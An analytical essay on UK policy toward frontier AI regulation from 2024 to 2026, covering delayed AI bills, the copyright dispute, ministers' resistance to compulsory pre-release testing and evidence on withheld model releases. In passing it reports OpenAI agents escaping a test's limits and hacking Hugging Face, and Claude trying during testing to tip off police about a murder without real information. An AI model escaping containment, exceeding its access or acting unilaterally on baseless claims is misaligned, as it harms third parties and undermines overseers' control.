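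Copyright became an issue for the AI bill because of a dispute over the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt with matters such as digital identity and health records. AI developers train their models on huge quantities of text, music and images, and British artists and publishers wanted to control this use of their work and be paid for it. Peers tried to amend the data bill to make AI companies disclose what they had trained on. MPs backed the government in resisting the amendments because ministers wanted to handle AI and copyright together in a separate process, Pinsent Masons reported. The wider AI bill would have given ministers a way to do so.

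In 2024 Kyle had promised to keep other issues out of the bill, but he was now adding copyright, one of the hardest. Whether officials should test a model for help with biological weapons has nothing to do with whether its developer should pay novelists. Because ministers combined the two, a safety measure on which the parties had largely agreed had to wait for a copyright settlement that nobody had found.

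Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. On 17 November the government told peers who asked about AI legislation that it could not "confirm the timing of any such Bill" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). On 3 December Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the science committee, asked Kendall for a yes or no on whether there would be an AI bill. Kendall said she was thinking about particular problems that might need action rather than "a big all-encompassing Bill", and Onwurah replied that this sounded like a no (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Secretary of State*, 2025).

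Kyle had promised a small bill covering a handful of companies. Ministers made it all-encompassing only in 2025, and Kendall could then reject the large bill without explaining what was wrong with the small one. Politico had already reported that a bill looked very unlikely, and Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) said her answer all but confirmed this.

The areas she had in mind mostly concerned children. Her officials had found that the Online Safety Act did not cover every AI chatbot, and she told the committee that she would legislate to close the gap if necessary. Two weeks later a junior minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in answer to a parliamentary question that "AI is already regulated in the UK", through data protection, competition, equality and sector-specific laws, according to Parallel Parliament. Narayan said the government would act where those laws fell short.

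Sunak's ministers had given much the same answer in their 2023 white paper, and it left the same gap. Equality law applies to an employer who uses a biased recruitment tool, but it does not give AISI the right to examine a new model from OpenAI.

The King opened the next session on 13 May 2026 with 37 bills, none of them an AI bill. DLA Piper's *UK The King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026) concluded that the government had chosen to deal with AI through reforms in particular sectors. The measure most relevant to AI companies, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses could test new products. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) found no plans for further regulation of AI, including on copyright.

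When the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Kendall on 8 July 2026 for her most significant achievements, she named a £500 million fund for British AI companies, a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, a ban on social media services for under-16s and her work for women in technology (*Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). In February 2024 Kyle's main argument for binding rules on frontier developers had been the harm that social media did to children. Labour had now acted against that harm but had not imposed binding rules on the developers.

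### Why ministers delayed

The explanation that Labour delayed the bill to align with Trump fits the events of early 2025 well, but the evidence for it comes from Labour figures whom the Guardian did not name. Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation* repeated the explanation in its account of the June delay and also cited a fear of deterring investment, but attributed neither to a minister.

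Ministers' public statements offer only indirect support. Vallance told the Lords in November 2024 that Labour's plan was "closer to the US approach" than to the EU's, because it dealt with new technologies and left individual sectors to their regulators. President Biden's order, which required developers to report on their work, was still in force then. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. After that, even a modest British law would have placed mostly American companies under duties that their own federal government had just lifted. Ministers had good reason to worry about Washington's reaction, but this cannot explain why they named no bill in July 2024, when Biden was still president.

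Growth is a better-documented reason for the delay, since Kendall called it her "No. 1 priority" in December 2025. But that does not show that she delayed the bill to protect growth, and her colleagues had argued that a law would help it. Vallance told the Lords that business leaders at an investment summit in October 2024, where companies pledged £24.3 billion for AI, had wanted some guidelines. Without them, he said, companies "do not have enough certainty and cannot progress".

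Kyle had also promised that the law would not raise the level of regulation. If investors believed him, they had little to fear from the bill, but they may have doubted that it would stay so modest. According to Board Stewardship, the original version would have made companies submit their systems for safety checks, which is more than Kyle had described to MPs.

Ministers openly cited copyright, and it explains the delay from June 2025 to spring 2026. Kendall told the committee that she would publish the government's full response on the subject by 18 March 2026, and the report appeared that month. Pinsent Masons' *The UK AI policy pivot signalled by new copyright reports* (2026) inferred from the report, and from remarks by the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, that the government now cared less about getting companies to train models in Britain and more about getting British businesses to use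 models trained elsewhere. Two months later ministers announced no law on either copyright or frontier safety. If they had postponed the safety measures only because of copyright, they could have separated the two again then.

The dispute may also have made ministers wary of introducing any AI bill, however short. Kyle complained in December 2024 that peers had tabled 230 amendments to the data bill, and the fight over training data followed. Peers would probably have attached the same demands to a bill on frontier models. No minister gave this as a reason, but it would explain why Kyle was so anxious to avoid a "Christmas tree" bill, one that collects many unrelated amendments.

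A shortage of parliamentary time is the weakest of the four explanations. Deniston and colleagues suggested competing priorities when the government was two weeks old, and it was a reasonable guess then. But the session lasted almost two years. Ministers included more than 35 bills in their first programme and 37 in their second. A short bill on a few companies would have taken less time than most of these, so ministers could have made time for it if they had wanted it enough.

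### The lapsed plan for compulsory tests

Some ministers apparently wanted to go further than they said in public. On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported that Starmer's government had begun work on compelling developers to submit their models for testing before release, but that the work lapsed during his last months in office. This would have gone beyond Vallance's position in 2024 by legally requiring developers to allow tests that had until then depended on their consent.

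Starmer's weak position is a simpler explanation for this last failure than Trump, growth or copyright. On the day of the May 2026 King's Speech, Westminster was preoccupied with whether he could survive as prime minister, according to Access Partnership's *A King's Speech full of process, and what it means for business* (2026). He had little authority for a dispute with the world's largest technology companies, and Andy Burnham replaced him before his ministers had put any such law to Parliament.

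## Burnham's ministers resist compulsory testing while MPs call for a law (autumn 2026)

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT. Science and innovation went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade under the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at DSIT under Starmer, became Minister for Artificial Intelligence, with posts in the Cabinet Office and the new department. He attended cabinet, but only as a minister of state, whereas Kyle and Kendall had each run a department. To get an AI bill, he would have to persuade more senior colleagues.

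In July, several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, still chair of the science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she also raised concerns about Matt Clifford, who had explained Sunak's voluntary agreement to MPs in 2023. Clifford had since taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic but intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest.

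Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI law and a new oversight body with powers over the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Much of its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), covered discrimination, privacy and redress, so its proposals reached well beyond frontier developers. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also wrote to ask what the government planned. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

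### Narayan's copyright argument

At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan sounded less open to a law. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could escape human control. His reasons were that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model based on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

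John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train a model on its own material or on material it has licensed. Using anything else may infringe copyright but is unlikely to be a crime, and the usual consequence is that the owners sue. Buyers thought Narayan was really referring to the difficulty and expense of licensing such large datasets, which a company with enough money could overcome.

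Even an outright ban on training in Britain would not have covered models that companies train abroad and sell to British customers. Breese's article also describes the case of Getty Images, which sued the developer Stability AI for copying its pictures to train an image generator. Getty dropped that part of its claim after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain. Copyright law also does not address whether a model is dangerous, since a developer could license all its training data and still release a model that helped someone attack a hospital.

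Narayan took a more flexible line in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October (Narayan, 2026). He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said the government would not rely on law alone. He argued that laws need expert institutions behind them, recalling that early laws to protect children in mills had achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed four factory inspectors to enforce them. AISI, by contrast, employs over a hundred technical experts but has no Act to enforce.

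In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, Narayan told developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." Sixteen companies had already promised much the same in Seoul in 2024, but he could not enforce that promise.

### What the cyber security bill covers

Ministers did have the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill before Parliament, but it mainly regulates the organisations that attackers target. It tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and IT providers, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Compulsory model testing would apply to AI developers before they release a model. The bill could limit the damage from an AI-assisted attack on a power company, but officials would not learn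 from it what the next model could do.

On 12 October the government said it would explore changes to the bill and the wider rules around it. These included ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and to protect essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight.

A few days later ministers tabled a new clause that appears to go much further. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. The clause could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith opposes the clause and may be giving its broadest reading. If she is right, ministers wanted discretion to order tests but resisted a general duty on developers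 to carry them out. That duty would require every frontier developer to submit each new model before release, whereas under the clause Smith describes, a developer might hear nothing from the government until a minister chose to act.

Parliament had still not passed the bill at the end of November, so AISI had no legal right to examine any model.

### The committee's case for a law

Byrne's committee opened its inquiry on 13 October by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that Britain had no legislative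 framework for frontier AI safety and identified ten gaps.

The committee praised AISI's work but pointed out that there was no statutory power to obtain models, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, as events in September had just shown. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. It was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reports that the company had restricted AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1 because of the American instruction.

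The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the White House reversed its decision in October and restored British testers' access. Butcher credits Narayan's lobbying for the reversal.

The committee also wanted independent verification of developers' safety claims. It noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee separately listed a power that Kyle's code had lacked, to restrict or halt deployment, which would settle such a disagreement.

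Mandatory incident reporting covers failures that testers miss or that occur during a company's own tests. One such failure was the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. Anthropic disclosed another, in which Claude tried during testing to send police a tip about an unsolved murder, though it had no real information about the case. Companies may disclose such incidents voluntarily, but Byrne's committee did not want the government to depend on that.

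The other six gaps were:

- definitions of acceptable harm and thresholds for risk;
- controls on training, containment and companies' own use of models before release;
- evidence of safety before release;
- safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
- liability and redress;
- protection for whistleblowers.

The committee did not think one Act could deal with everything. It proposed targeted legislation alongside a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, an international convention and criminal penalties for misusing models.

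It presented all this as a way to increase growth, arguing that people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust. Using OECD estimates, it calculated that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to economic output, but this figure does not show how much a safety law would add.

### Burnham looks abroad and Reynolds rejects a testing law

Burnham agreed with much of the committee's diagnosis. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs who question the prime minister, that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out four "guardrails" on which he wanted urgent international agreement:

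- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene;
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third closely resemble the committee's proposals on incident reporting and verification. But the committee wanted Parliament to act at home, while Burnham planned to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. In the meantime he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

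*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) places the Manchester summit in November 2027. If Burnham waited for it before drafting a law, he would have less than two years left before an election. He would also need Donald Trump to agree to a compact, and Trump, according to Butcher, had argued that American developers should largely police themselves. Even then, the compact would not bind OpenAI in Britain unless Parliament turned its terms into law.

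Reynolds gave the clearest case against a domestic law on 6 December, in an interview on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*. He rejected a legal duty to submit frontier models for independent testing before release. His main fear was that Britain would be left worse off if it took such a step and, "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He also said that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he also pointed to the concentration of frontier development in the United States and China. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports him saying that it was "not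 as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

Days earlier Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had said that testing before release should become the norm. Reynolds could accept that as long as companies agreed to it and no law required it.

### Would a testing law cost Britain access?

Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is a good answer to the claim that Britain has nobody to regulate, because Parliament already sets safety rules for imported medicines and cars and could do the same for a chatbot with British customers. Google DeepMind, although American-owned, also has its headquarters in London.

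Byrne's answer is limited, as his own committee acknowledged when it reported that most leading developers were outside Britain's jurisdiction. Chinese companies increasingly publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download and run them. A condition of sale would not stop someone in Leeds from using such a model, or someone abroad from using it to attack a British hospital.

It also does not remove Reynolds's main fear, because a company that dislikes the terms can still choose not to sell in Britain. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of them in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. The report tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to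 regulation.

Reynolds is therefore right that companies sometimes keep products out of a country because of its laws. But the main legal obstacle was data protection, especially rules on training with personal data. The report found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act, or any regulation other than data protection, had caused a delay. Smith cites the 7 per cent figure as a warning against the new clause in the cyber bill, but Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. In the first five months of 2026, companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model.

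A testing duty might also be easier to satisfy than data protection law. A company that has trained a model on personal data it had no right to use may be unable to remove the data afterwards. Letting officials test a finished model would take some time and require the company to trust them with its secrets, but Parliament could reduce the delay by giving AISI a deadline.

The evidence contains no clear case of a company withholding a model because of testing rules, but this does not show that a testing law would be harmless. Companies have faced few such rules, and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, after the period GovAI studied. The EU is also a much larger market than Britain, so a company might accept rules there that it would reject in Britain.

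The better-documented threat to British access came from the American government. In June 2026 it blocked Anthropic's Mythos model over safety concerns, and a fortnight later it let the company supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). According to GovAI's report, American export controls also led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, a model it had made widely available, and American security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Britain's lack of a testing law at the time did not protect its access.

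Reynolds could instead conclude from the same events that an administration ready to withhold models for its own reasons might also withhold them in response to a British law. According to a Guardian report that Constantin cites, officials also feared that a new regulator could cause AISI to lose the early access to American models that it had just regained through negotiation.

If Parliament had already made testing by AISI a condition of sale when the White House intervened in September, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to defy their own government or postpone their British launches until American officials had finished and AISI had done its tests. British businesses might have waited weeks for models their American competitors were already using. Without a law, the companies could launch on time but British testers had to wait. Under a compulsory scheme, ministers would have had to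 decide whether a check before release was worth the delay.

That choice arises only if testing is a condition of release. A company could report a serious incident, protect its whistleblowers or hand over its own test results without delaying a launch. Reynolds's argument is much weaker against duties like these, and Burnham already wanted developers to report incidents quickly. Ministers could have put a narrow reporting bill to Parliament while they negotiated over testing.

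### How Reynolds's case differs from Sunak's

Sunak had expected AISI's tests to provide the knowledge needed for a later law, and three years later they had provided much of it. According to Constantin, AISI found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours. By Sunak's reasoning, such findings bring a law closer. They don't affect Reynolds's objection, because the models will still come from the United States and China however much AISI learns. His objection would lose its force only if other countries adopted similar rules or ministers became confident that companies would accept British ones.

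Kyle had promised to bind the companies at Bletchley even though most of them were American too. Since then, Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rules, and his administration had shown it was willing to keep models from British testers. Labour ministers could reasonably say that the risk of losing access had grown since they made their promise, but with their own prime minister warning of a tipping point, they could not say that the models had become less dangerous.

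It is unclear whether the Conservative front bench would now support a testing law. Byrne's committee has two Conservatives, seven Labour MPs and two Liberal Democrats, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights has three Conservatives, but committee members do not speak for their party. The conditions that Donelan set in government could support either position. After September 2026 it was hard to be confident that every company would keep its voluntary commitments, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had acted at the White House's request. But a Conservative who shared Reynolds's fear of losing the best models could still object that compulsory testing would unduly damage innovation.
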